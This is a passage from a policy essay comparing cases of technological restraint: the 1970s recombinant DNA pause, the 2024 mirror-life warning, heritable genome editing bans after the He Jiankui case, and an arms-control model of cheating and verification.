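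The most useful idea at Asilomar was to weaken the bacteria. Physical containment can fail when people leave doors open or spill things, but a bacterium that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory will die if it escapes. For its main grade of weakened bacteria, the NIH later required evidence that no more than one cell in 100 million could perpetuate the added DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so about ten might do so after a spill of that size.

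### The NIH guidelines and private firms

The NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. They set out four levels of physical containment and three grades of bacterial host, and they banned the most dangerous experiments. Each institution had to set up a committee to check its researchers' plans.

The NIH could enforce these rules because it paid for much of American academic biology. A researcher who ignored them could lose a grant, and a 1978 revision required institutions that took NIH money for recombinant DNA to apply the rules to their privately funded projects too. Journals provided another check, since papers have to describe their methods and an editor could reject one that described a forbidden experiment.

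This system worked imperfectly. In 1977, a team at Boyer's university cloned the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, repeated the work with an approved plasmid and published those results. The breach became public only when a journalist wrote about it months later.

Private firms without NIH grants had no legal duty to follow the guidelines. Boyer had co-founded one of the first such firms, Genentech, in April 1976. Most firms said they complied voluntarily. They had reason to, because they worked with university scientists who were bound by the guidelines and because Congress was considering more than a dozen bills to regulate everyone, though none passed. Britain closed this gap in 1978 with workplace safety regulations that applied to companies as well as universities.

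### The citizens' review in Cambridge

In 1976, Harvard University planned to build a laboratory for moderate-risk experiments in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings where scientists from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued on both sides. In July the city council asked for a three-month halt to moderate-risk and high-risk work, and later extended the halt. It also appointed a review board of residents who had no part in the research, including a nurse, an engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil.

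The board questioned scientists for months. In January 1977 it unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with a few extra safeguards and a city committee to oversee it. The city council made the recommendations law in February. The ordinance applied to every laboratory in the city, whoever paid for it, while Congress failed to pass a similar law for the whole country.

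The Cambridge residents agreed to the research after asking for somewhat more caution than the NIH did, although many scientists had feared that lay people would ban what they did not understand. Many biotechnology companies later settled in the city, so the ordinance evidently didn't deter them.

### Why the NIH relaxed the rules

The NIH's 1978 revision of its guidelines exempted about a third of recombinant DNA experiments. By the early 1980s, scientists could do most recombinant DNA work with ordinary precautions, and the NIH had replaced its bans with case-by-case approval.

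Part of the evidence for this came from volunteers who swallowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. British researchers reported in 1975 that the bacteria disappeared from the volunteers' guts within days. In June 1977, infectious disease specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that added DNA was very unlikely to turn K-12 into an epidemic pathogen. NIH scientists then tested the danger directly in a high-security laboratory by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The live bacteria did not infect the mice, and the few DNA preparations that did were far less infectious than the virus.

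Critics reasonably objected at the time that most of this evidence concerned a single weakened strain, while the relaxed rules covered much more. But biologists have since done enormous numbers of these experiments, and no known epidemic has resulted. Watson later regretted signing the letter. The danger turned out to be small, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and finding out was worth delaying some experiments by seven months.

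### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept biological weapons and the deliberate alteration of human genes off the agenda. They invited few people from outside science, and Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private.

Asilomar's omission of weapons looks worse now than it did then. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was building up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to make pathogens resistant to antibiotics. This work is close to the first type of experiment the Berg letter asked scientists to defer.

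Berg replied that a meeting of a few days could reach agreement only if it kept to laboratory safety, which its participants understood. Governments had also just banned biological weapons by treaty, and a declaration by biologists would hardly have stopped a secret military programme. This answer is good on weapons but weaker on public involvement. Journalists attended, and citizens joined the debate in Cambridge and in Congress, but by then the scientists had settled which questions were up for discussion.

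### The mirror-life warning

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed building blocks for DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution cannot produce such a bacterium, because every molecule would have to flip at once, so somebody would have to build it.

Scientists had raised the possible danger of mirror life as early as 1992, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. But *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that others were enthusiastic, hoping that mirror organisms would not interact with natural life and so would be safe to experiment on. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded $3 million for work towards mirror cells.

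In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues argued that this same isolation could make a mirror bacterium catastrophic. It could live on nutrients that have no handedness, as common bacteria such as *E. coli* can. If it entered a body through a cut, the immune system might barely detect it, since immune defences recognise molecules by their shape. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist being broken into the fragments that alert the immune system and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Outdoors, the viruses that kill natural bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. The bacterium could then spread through many ecosystems and repeatedly infect people, animals and plants.

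The warning carried weight because of who signed it. Two of the 38 authors wrote for Think Global Health that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. Several had wanted to build mirror life themselves. In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two of them, Adamala and Glass, describe starting work on a mirror cell around 2018. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that recipients of the 2019 grant were among those who changed their minds.

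Weakened bacteria, the solution of 1975, did not reassure Adamala and colleagues. They accept that a mirror bacterium could be made to depend on a laboratory nutrient, but say that somebody could then remove this safeguard fairly easily. They also distrust physical containment. If 50 laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for 20 years, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of a leak in any year, the chance of at least one leak would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). That might be tolerable for a strain that dies out in the gut within days, but not for one that nobody could remove once it had escaped.

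### What would stop and what could continue

The group opposes research aimed at creating a mirror bacterium, even a weakened one, unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It also wants to prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a set of mirror proteins sufficient to build a cell. Under its proposal, governments would consider monitoring sales of mirror DNA and its building blocks.

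Chemists could keep making individual mirror molecules, which make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. One such drug, etelcalcetide, already treats dialysis patients and consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. Most research on synthetic cells of normal handedness could also continue.

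When they issued the warning, the authors thought mirror life was at least a decade away. Chemists had made pieces of mirror DNA about a thousand letters long, while the smallest genome of any bacterium built in a laboratory has about 531,000. In related work, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported in 2026 a synthetic cell of normal handedness that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations.

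### Funders and governments in late 2026

Follow-up meetings took place in Paris and Manchester in 2025 and in Singapore in September 2026. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* reports that Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025. The UN Scientific Advisory Board said in March 2026 that international guardrails should be in place well before mirror life becomes possible, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium.

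The most concrete step came in July 2026, when the United States Government (2026) prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms. A scientist who fails to recognise and report forbidden work may lose existing grants and be barred from new federal life-science funding for up to five years. Institutions that receive federal money for life-science research must also report relevant projects funded by others. But the government acknowledges in the policy that stopping all American entities would require further legislation. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow similar procedures, much as the NIH did with companies in 1976.

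Several charitable funders have said they will not pay for attempts to create mirror organisms, according to the Wikipedia article *Mirror-image life*. No binding global ban exists, and the Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life.

### Doubts about the risk and the limits

Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, so the warning rests on inference from related experiments. Asimov Press points out that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the group's technical report. A mirror bacterium would find less to eat than its natural rivals, which might keep it from spreading. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* argues that discussion has concentrated on the dangers, and also describes possible benefits.

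The case for creating mirror bacteria is weakest on benefits. Chemists can make mirror drugs without them, and NTI's *Risky Business* finds no practical use for the bacteria themselves. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) asked whether such research answers a serious threat, whether experts have weighed it and whether its risks can be reduced. They concluded that creating mirror organisms does not meet these criteria. This is striking because they have been fierce supporters of experiments that give pathogens dangerous new properties, as their critic Wain-Hobson notes in *More tedium to call out*.

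Scientists disagree more about how early to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, would make mirror drugs much easier to produce but would also be a major step towards a living mirror cell. Some scientists consider it the red line, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist whose laboratory makes large mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against stopping this kind of molecular research, which he thinks is valuable and still very far from producing an organism. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* says there is no established way to decide which work to restrict and which only to monitor.

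### The two pauses compared

Both pauses began in small fields whose leading researchers were willing to stop. Recombinant DNA attracted hardly any commercial money in 1974, but Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's technique that November, during the pause, and Genentech was founded within two years. A pause of several years would have had to withstand pressure from investors as well as impatient scientists. Mirror molecules already attract commercial interest, but mirror bacteria offer companies little that chemistry can't provide.

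No government is known to be racing to build mirror life either. A mirror bacterium would make a poor weapon for most states because it could kill their own people and crops. But outsiders also knew very little about the Soviet programme in 1975, so the lack of a known effort should be treated with caution.

Scientists have more time to act on mirror life than they had on recombinant DNA. In the 1970s, hundreds of laboratories were soon able to splice DNA, while building a mirror bacterium would take large sums and several technical breakthroughs. But the mirror-life pause also has to last much longer. Researchers could settle most doubts about recombinant DNA by feeding weakened bacteria to volunteers and mice. With mirror life, they can test how immune cells react to individual molecules, but the decisive experiment would require the organism that the pause is meant to prevent, so researchers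 may never get the evidence that would end it.

So far, the people who have stopped did so because they became convinced of the danger, and nobody else could have built a mirror bacterium. The pause has not yet been tested by a capable group that wants to proceed. If such a group had private money and worked in a country without a ban, funders would have no grant to withdraw, and journals could refuse its paper only after the bacterium existed.

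## Heritable genome editing: national bans and professional sanctions

Unlike the pause on mirror life, which has held so far, the pause on heritable genome editing has been broken. In 2018 a Chinese scientist with the skill, the money and the help of a fertility clinic announced that he had made babies from edited embryos, although leading scientists had called this irresponsible three years earlier. A court sent him to prison, and nobody has announced another such birth since.

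### What the bans cover

Most gene editing in medicine changes *somatic* cells, which play no part in reproduction, so a patient's children do not inherit the change. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its first CRISPR-based treatment, for sickle cell disease, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). CRISPR is a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. The Regulatory Review's *Editing the Human Genome* (2024) counts the United States, Britain and China among the many countries that have allowed trials of somatic editing.

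Some countries also let scientists edit human embryos in the laboratory, provided nobody uses the embryos to start a pregnancy. Britain licenses such research on embryos up to 14 days old. The University of Cambridge (2026) reported in June that its scientists had edited embryos to study NANOG, a gene active in early development.

Governments forbid placing an edited embryo in a womb. The rule is clear but hard to enforce in advance, because the laboratory work looks the same whether a scientist means to study the embryo or transfer it. Once a team has perfected the permitted laboratory work, it needs only a routine clinical procedure to transfer the embryo.

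### Why editing embryos is not yet safe

CRISPR normally cuts both strands of the DNA and leaves the cell to repair the break. It sometimes cuts in the wrong place (an *off-target edit*), and the repair can go wrong even in the right place. Embryos repair these breaks especially poorly. CRISPR deleted large sections of chromosomes, and sometimes whole chromosomes, when Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University used it on human embryos, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Advanced Gene Editing Provides Essential Tool for Studying Early Human Embryonic Development* (2026).

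*Base editing* is gentler because it swaps one DNA letter for another without cutting both strands. Egli's team tried it on two sites in human embryos and found no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, according to the preprint *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*. But the embryos stopped developing when the researchers supplied the editor as RNA instead of protein. Most of the edited embryos were also *mosaics*, meaning their cells did not all have the same DNA, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

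Mosaicism makes it hard to check an embryo before a pregnancy, because a clinic can safely remove only a few cells. If the edit has failed in 10% of the cells, a test of five randomly chosen cells would miss the failure 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Real tests are even less informative, because clinics take the cells from the part of the embryo that becomes the placenta.

The preprint suggests that editing five to twelve hours after fertilisation could prevent mosaicism. But nobody can test an embryo that young for the faulty gene, so a clinic might have to edit healthy embryos along with affected ones. When *Nature* published the study in September 2026, its first author, Štěpán Jeřábek, said that many safety questions had to be resolved before anyone could consider clinical use (IOCB Prague's *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026)). An error in an embryo, unlike one in a somatic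 treatment, could also be passed on to the person's children and grandchildren.

### The He Jiankui case

He Jiankui was a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. It then used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Twin girls were born from the edited embryos in October 2018, and a third child was born in 2019.

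The children did not need editing to avoid their fathers' infection, because clinics can prevent transmission by washing the sperm. The editing may not protect them later in life either. One twin still had a normal copy of CCR5, and neither had the natural variant known to give resistance.

The experiment depended partly on fraud. Chinese investigators said that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval and had other people take the fathers' blood tests, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. So some of the clinic's staff may not have known what they were helping to do.

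Several scientists abroad knew about He Jiankui's work before it became public. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He Jiankui's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved, but he remained an adviser until the news broke. Stephen Quake of Stanford University, who had once supervised He Jiankui, also heard about the pregnancy, and Stanford later cleared him of misconduct. Others had learned of the plan and tried to talk He Jiankui out of it. None of them made it public, and it was not obvious which authority they should have told.

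On 25 November 2018, Antonio Regalado of MIT Technology Review reported that he had found the experiment in a Chinese clinical trial register, where the team had entered it only that month. Hours later the Associated Press, which He Jiankui had briefed in advance, reported the births, and He released videos about them. He was due to speak at an international summit on genome editing that was about to open in Hong Kong.

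Detection therefore depended heavily on the offender's wish for credit. A scientist willing to stay silent would not have registered the trial or talked to reporters. The twins were already several weeks old by then, so the system failed to detect the violation early enough to respond.

Punishment was more effective. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's experiment almost at once, his university dismissed him, and journals rejected his paper. In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China had no law that specifically criminalized transferring an edited embryo, so the court convicted all three of practising medicine illegally.

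After his release from prison in April 2022, He Jiankui opened a laboratory in Beijing and said he would work on gene therapy for muscular dystrophy. In 2023 he proposed new embryo research, this time on Alzheimer's disease. Hong Kong granted him a visa for skilled workers that year, then withdrew it. He was able to continue his career, but other scientists had seen him punished for the experiment. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness but would wait for official permission. The health ministry called the idea premature.

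### National laws

Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the policies of 106 countries in 2020 and found relevant documents in 96. The table gives their counts for those 96, as reported in the Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*. The centre is an advocacy group that opposes heritable editing, and some of its staff worked on the survey.

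| Policy | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Editing embryos, eggs or sperm for laboratory research only |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited outright | 70 | 19 |
| Prohibited with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear or silent | 21 | 62 |

These counts do not measure how well the bans would work. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn say they classified the texts without speculating about how courts might apply them or legislatures might revise them (*Response to Levrier re*, 2021). A rule may also carry no penalty. Japan's guidelines, for example, forbade researchers to transfer an edited embryo but set no penalties (Kyodo News, *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos*, 2025).

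Japan enacted a law on 17 July 2026 that punishes anyone who places a gene-edited embryo in a human or animal womb with up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"*. Scientists may still do basic research if they send the government their plans and wait 60 days. The penalties take effect on 24 July 2027, the Ukrainian outlet UA.News reports.

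China had already changed its criminal code because of the He Jiankui case. Since March 2021, Article 336 has covered implanting edited or cloned human embryos, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*. The gravest offences carry up to seven years in prison, more than twice He's sentence.

The American ban works indirectly, through a condition, or *rider*, that Congress has attached to the law funding the FDA since December 2015. A company needs the FDA's clearance to test a new treatment on people, and a trial may normally begin 30 days after the agency receives an application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves a deliberately edited embryo, and the law treats such an application as never received. The 30 days therefore never start, and no trial can lawfully begin.

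The rider lapses unless Congress renews it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee restored it a few weeks later. Congress kept it in the funding law for the 2026 budget year, and NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) described the ban as still in force two days before that year ended. In mid-November, a Senate committee was still releasing funding bills for 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The rider also does little to restrain an American company that takes its embryos to a clinic abroad.

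### International agreements and guidance

The Oviedo Convention, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 1997, is the only binding international treaty that directly addresses heritable editing. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of any descendants. About 30 European countries have ratified the convention. Britain and Germany have not signed it, though both have national bans. The convention has no inspectors, and each government has to punish breaches under its own law.

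Scientists have set looser standards at a series of international summits. In 2015 the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the technique was safe and society broadly agreed on its use. At the Hong Kong summit in 2018 they again called the risks too great, but said it was time to define a "translational pathway" towards trials, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. In 2023 they were firmer again, saying that safety had not been established and the public debate was unfinished.

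In 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a framework that asked governments to oversee genome editing research and register clinical trials. It also recommended a confidential way to report malpractice, which might have helped the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's experiment. The WHO can only advise governments. It was supposed to review progress after three years, but *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found no published assessment by the end of 2025.

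### The cloning treaty that failed

Seventy-five countries ban heritable genome editing, and none openly favours it. The Center for Genetics and Society thinks a global treaty could be within reach, but governments were also nearly unanimous in opposing the cloning of babies and failed to agree on a treaty.

In 2001, France and Germany asked the United Nations to negotiate a binding ban on *reproductive cloning*, which means creating a child who is a genetic copy of another person. Almost every government supported that aim. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted the treaty to also ban cloning embryos for medical research, because they believed creating and destroying human embryos was wrong. Britain, Belgium and China, among others, wanted to permit such research and would accept only the narrower ban.

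Both sides wanted to ban reproductive cloning, but they could not agree on a treaty limited to that. Supporters of a broader ban feared that such a treaty would implicitly approve research cloning. In November 2003, a General Assembly committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005, the Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on governments to prohibit all forms of human cloning that are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. Countries that permitted research cloning said they would continue to allow it.

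The same dispute could easily stop a treaty on heritable editing. In the Baylis survey, 23 countries prohibited editing for laboratory research and 11 explicitly permitted it. A narrow treaty could let each country decide on laboratory research, but that option also existed in 2001. *Heritable Genome Editing in a Global Context* (Rosemann, Balen and colleagues, 2019) describes differences in values and health care around the world as a central obstacle. A treaty would also add little in countries that already have bans, and the few governments that hoped to attract clinics could stay out.

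### The calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, a few months after the Hong Kong summit, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a moratorium. They included Baylis; Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, who had helped develop CRISPR; and Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 call for a pause in recombinant DNA research. They asked governments to promise not to allow any pregnancy with edited embryos for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow such pregnancies if it gave public notice, explained its reasons and had broad support at home. The proposal did not cover laboratory research or somatic treatment.

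Some leading scientists opposed the proposed moratorium. Jennifer Doudna, another of CRISPR's inventors, preferred strict regulation and worried that a moratorium would have no definite end. David Baltimore, who had signed Berg's letter in 1974 and chaired the organising committees of the first two genome editing summits, thought firm rules were a poor fit for a fast-moving science. The plan's fixed period partly addressed Doudna's concern. Baltimore's objection is harder to dismiss, though the rule was not very firm, because each country could drop it after five years.

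No group of governments adopted the plan. The pause has outlasted the proposed five years even without it, so a formal moratorium might have changed little between 2019 and 2024. It could have been more useful now, because countries would already have agreed on the steps to take before approving a first trial.

In May 2025, three bodies representing the cell and gene therapy field called for a ten-year global ban, citing safety, weak medical need, and social and ethical risks (Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*). They estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Their members include companies that sell or develop somatic treatments. A disaster with an edited baby could damage public trust in those treatments, so the companies have a commercial reason as well as an ethical one to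 support the ban. After Egli's team released its results in June 2026, the stem cell biologist Knoepfler renewed the call for a temporary moratorium in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026).

### Companies that want to edit embryos

The table lists four American companies that have set out to edit embryos since 2024. Two have already closed.

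| Company | Stated aim | Where it planned to work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Find out whether newer editors can safely prevent serious inherited disease | San Francisco, with reported interest in the United Arab Emirates | Doing research |
| Origin Genomics | Correct disease mutations in embryos | Only in the United States | Testing editors in the laboratory |
| Manhattan Genomics | End genetic disease by editing embryos | New York | Closed in March 2026 |
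| Bootstrap Bio | Prevent disease and enhance traits such as intelligence | California, with possible trials on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated zone in Honduras | Closed in late 2025 |

A WIRED article carried by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures to money problems and internal conflict. Cathy Tie, who co-founded Manhattan Genomics, blamed its closure on a dispute between the founders and started Origin Genomics the same month.

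Preventive has raised about $30 million and promises not to begin human trials before establishing safety, according to Business Standard (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal. Its backers include Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. Undark reports that one of its advisers helped invent *prime editing*, another method that avoids cutting both DNA strands. In one recent study of somatic cells, prime editing caused unintended insertions or deletions in fewer than one in 500 edits, though that figure may not hold for embryos.

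Origin's scientists extract stem cells from donated embryos and test which editors can correct the mutations. Tie told NPR that she hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the rider. She also says that Origin will not try to enhance children, and that He Jiankui, with whom she had a personal relationship after his release, is not involved in the company. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise the summits, still worries that Origin is giving families false hope and could set the field back by rushing.

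Neither surviving company may start a pregnancy with an edited embryo in the United States, but both may edit embryos in the laboratory with private money. For about three decades, Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos. Because embryo scientists already get their money elsewhere, the government cannot use funding to restrain their work the way the National Institutes of Health could with recombinant DNA research.

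### Why so few have tried

Editing embryos does not require rare materials. Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of Preventive, estimated in 2024 that embryo editing could cost as little as a few thousand dollars. Fertility clinics are common, and in 2023 American women had about 96,000 babies through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that effective governance usually focuses on physical things that somebody can monitor and control. In heritable editing, the best candidate for such control is the clinic, because anyone attempting it needs eggs, an embryo laboratory and a doctor to transfer the embryo.

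Doctors and embryologists can lose their licences, so they have a strong reason to refuse to take part in heritable editing. Clinics are therefore a useful chokepoint inside a country with a firm ban, but a weak one worldwide, because a company needs only one willing clinic. Within days of He Jiankui's announcement, a fertility clinic in Dubai had asked him for training. R. Alta Charo, an American specialist in law and bioethics, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism" for this reason. At a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025, Max Berry, co-founder of the company Nucleostream, suggested implanting edited embryos abroad and thought a well-funded group could do it in 12 to 24 months.

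Patent holders also have some control. The Broad Institute, an American research centre that licenses base and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences forbid heritable use. An investor-backed company can hardly ignore that restriction. But Origin is developing its own editors, which might reduce its dependence on such licences, and a small clinic in another country might never seek a licence.

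Low demand probably explains more of the restraint than bans or sanctions do. A couple at risk of passing on a disease can usually use IVF and choose an embryo without the mutation. If one parent has a single faulty copy of a gene that causes disease by itself, about half of the couple's embryos will be free of it. Couples need editing to have a healthy child related to both of them only if every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, described in Undark, put the number of such births in the United States at fewer than a dozen a year. There are more of these couples elsewhere, perhaps 200 in India with the blood disorder beta thalassaemia and potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

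The companies have identified couples who produce few embryos as a larger group to help. If each embryo has a 50% chance of carrying a mutation, a couple with three embryos has a one-in-eight chance that all three are affected. Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who invested in Origin and gave it three affected embryos, obtained one healthy embryo after several rounds of IVF and then lost the pregnancy. Editing would not necessarily solve their problem, because it can also damage embryos. Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor, says embryo editing would help "a fraction of a fraction of a fraction" of people, according to TecnoAndroid's *Editing genetico degli embrioni, Cathy Tie*.

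Enhancement could create far more demand, since any parent might want a cleverer or healthier child. Berry told the Berkeley meeting that heritable editing is useful only for enhancement, because screening already deals with most disease. Intelligence depends on many genes that each have a small effect, so editing a few would probably achieve little. Parents might still pay for it, and some already pay companies to rank their embryos by predicted IQ.

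Governments have shown no comparable interest. An edited child takes about twenty years to grow up, and no army gains an advantage by starting first. A country that forbids the technique therefore has little reason to worry about a rival that permits it, and the new companies have not changed this.

Companies such as Preventive and Origin are most clearly weakening the reputational deterrent. A university scientist who wanted to edit embryos for pregnancy risked losing colleagues, grants and the chance to publish even before 2018, and the risk grew afterwards. Alexis Komor, a gene-editing researcher in San Diego, told Scientific American that American academics had a "gentleman's agreement" limiting laboratory work on embryos, and that Egli's team may have broken it. Egli replied that the toxicity his team found is a reason not to edit embryos without a medical need. A company founder does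 not need academics' approval as long as investors and customers are enthusiastic, though Preventive and Origin evidently still want the support of respectable advisers and regulators.

A company selling embryo editing would have to advertise, which would make it easier to detect than a scientist working in secret. Its customers could still keep quiet, and if the edit copied a common natural variant, a DNA test of the child might not reveal it. A government with a ban at home would have to decide whether to punish parents or doctors for editing an embryo in a country where that is legal.

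## What separates the cases that held from those that did not

The table compares the preceding cases. "Demand" means how much the people or states able to build the technology wanted it, and "enforcer" means whoever could punish a violator.

| Case | Form of restraint | Supply concentration | Verifiability | Demand | Enforcer | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Nonproliferation | High until about 1970, lower since | Good at declared sites, weak at hidden ones | Strong in a few states | Suppliers, the Security Council, the United States | Nine nuclear states, far fewer than Kennedy feared |
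| Nuclear tests | Partial ban, then a general ban not yet in force | None among the nuclear powers | Good, except for very small explosions | Strong until the 1990s | Other powers, which could resume testing | Only three countries have tested since 1996 |
| American and Russian missiles | Numerical caps, and a ban on one class | None | Good for launchers, harder for warheads | Strong | Each side's ability to rearm | Limits mostly held for decades, none left since February 2026 |
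| Chemical weapons | Ban on use, then on possession | Low | Good for declared stocks, patchy in industry | Weak in strong armies, stronger in desperate governments | Treaty members, occasionally with air strikes | Declared stocks destroyed, but Syria cheated |
| Biological weapons | Ban on possession | Low, apart from DNA orders | Poor | Weak in most states, strong in the Soviet Union | The Security Council, on paper | Huge Soviet violation, little spread elsewhere |
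| Recombinant DNA | Moratorium | Low after the first months | Informal, through publication | Strong among scientists | Funders and journals | Pause kept for seven months, then lifted |
| Mirror life | Pause with no end date | Few teams have the skills | Poor if the work were secret | Weak | Funders | Held since 2024, but untested |
| Heritable genome editing | National bans | Low, though clinics are a local chokepoint | Poor before a birth | Weak so far | Courts and medical regulators | One known violation, three children |

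Not all the successes involved concentrated supply. The missile treaties bound two countries that made everything they needed themselves, and governments destroyed their chemical weapons although any industrial country could make more. Verification explains the successes somewhat better, but the pause on mirror life has held with almost no verification.

Demand seems to matter more than supply concentration or verification. Where few people wanted the technology, restraint mostly held regardless of the other conditions. In the harder tests, where demand was strong, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly kept the missile limits, which each could check, but the Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban, which had no means of verification. Eight cases are too few, however, to separate the effects of conditions that often change together.

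### When cheating does not pay

Coe and Vaynman model how these conditions combine. They start from the fact that arming is expensive, so two rivals could both gain by agreeing to the outcome that arming would produce and saving the money. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating. But a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect, so Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states refuse.

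In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watching state makes concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it detects cheating. Without inspections, the deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. Trying to arm costs k per period and succeeds each period with probability λ. G is the gain from being armed, compared with being caught and punished. The left-hand side is what a cheating state expects to lose. S is the value the deal saves by sparing both states an arms race or a war, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. A successful attempt becomes public at once, so a cheating state loses S with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). δ is the weight the states give to the next period relative to the present one.

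Suppose δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.2 and S = 2, in arbitrary units. If G is 12, the right-hand side is 0.94, and τ must be at least about 0.44. This table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change from the example | Detection needed in each period (τ) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.44 |
| The weapon is worth half as much (G = 6) | 0.11 |
| Arming is half as likely to succeed in a period (λ = 0.05) | 0.15 |
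| Arming is more likely to succeed (λ = 0.15) | 0.76 |
| Each attempt costs twice as much (k = 0.4) | 0.32 |
| The deal saves more (S = 3) | 0.26 |

Supply concentration affects λ and k because suppliers can withhold an input, making each attempt to arm cost more and less likely to succeed soon. In the example, halving λ cuts the detection needed by about two thirds. Supply controls and verification can therefore partly replace each other, and a state that learns to make the input at home needs closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman say that states skilled in nuclear technology also need closer monitoring. They add that a limit of a hundred bombs needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs would matter less.

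A deal never needs certain detection to hold. With τ at 0.44, a state that kept trying to arm would have about a one in five chance of succeeding before its rival caught it, but the deal would still hold because the attempt is not worth the risk.

### What inspectors learn on the way

If satellites and spies cannot detect cheating often enough, the inspected state has to admit inspectors, and in the model the deal must then also meet a security requirement. The watching state must value the deal more than exploiting what its inspectors have learned, and the inspected state must value it more than expelling them and arming openly.

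In the example, the two states have 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 units to divide. Suppose that a conflict without inspections would give the watching state 15 and the other state 3, which leaves the S of 2, and that the other state could expect 15 once armed, which gives the G of 12. The security requirement then fails if inspections raise what the watching state can expect from a conflict from 15 to more than about 16, so even a modest leak of military information could rule out the deal.

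In the model, if there were no such leaks, rivals would always find a deal, because a state could let its rival see as much as the rival needed. This strong conclusion depends on some convenient assumptions, such as that the watching state never sees cheating where there is none. Coe and Vaynman say that a few false alarms would change little but that many would make a deal harder to sustain. False alarms could easily be common in biology, where innocent laboratories look suspicious.

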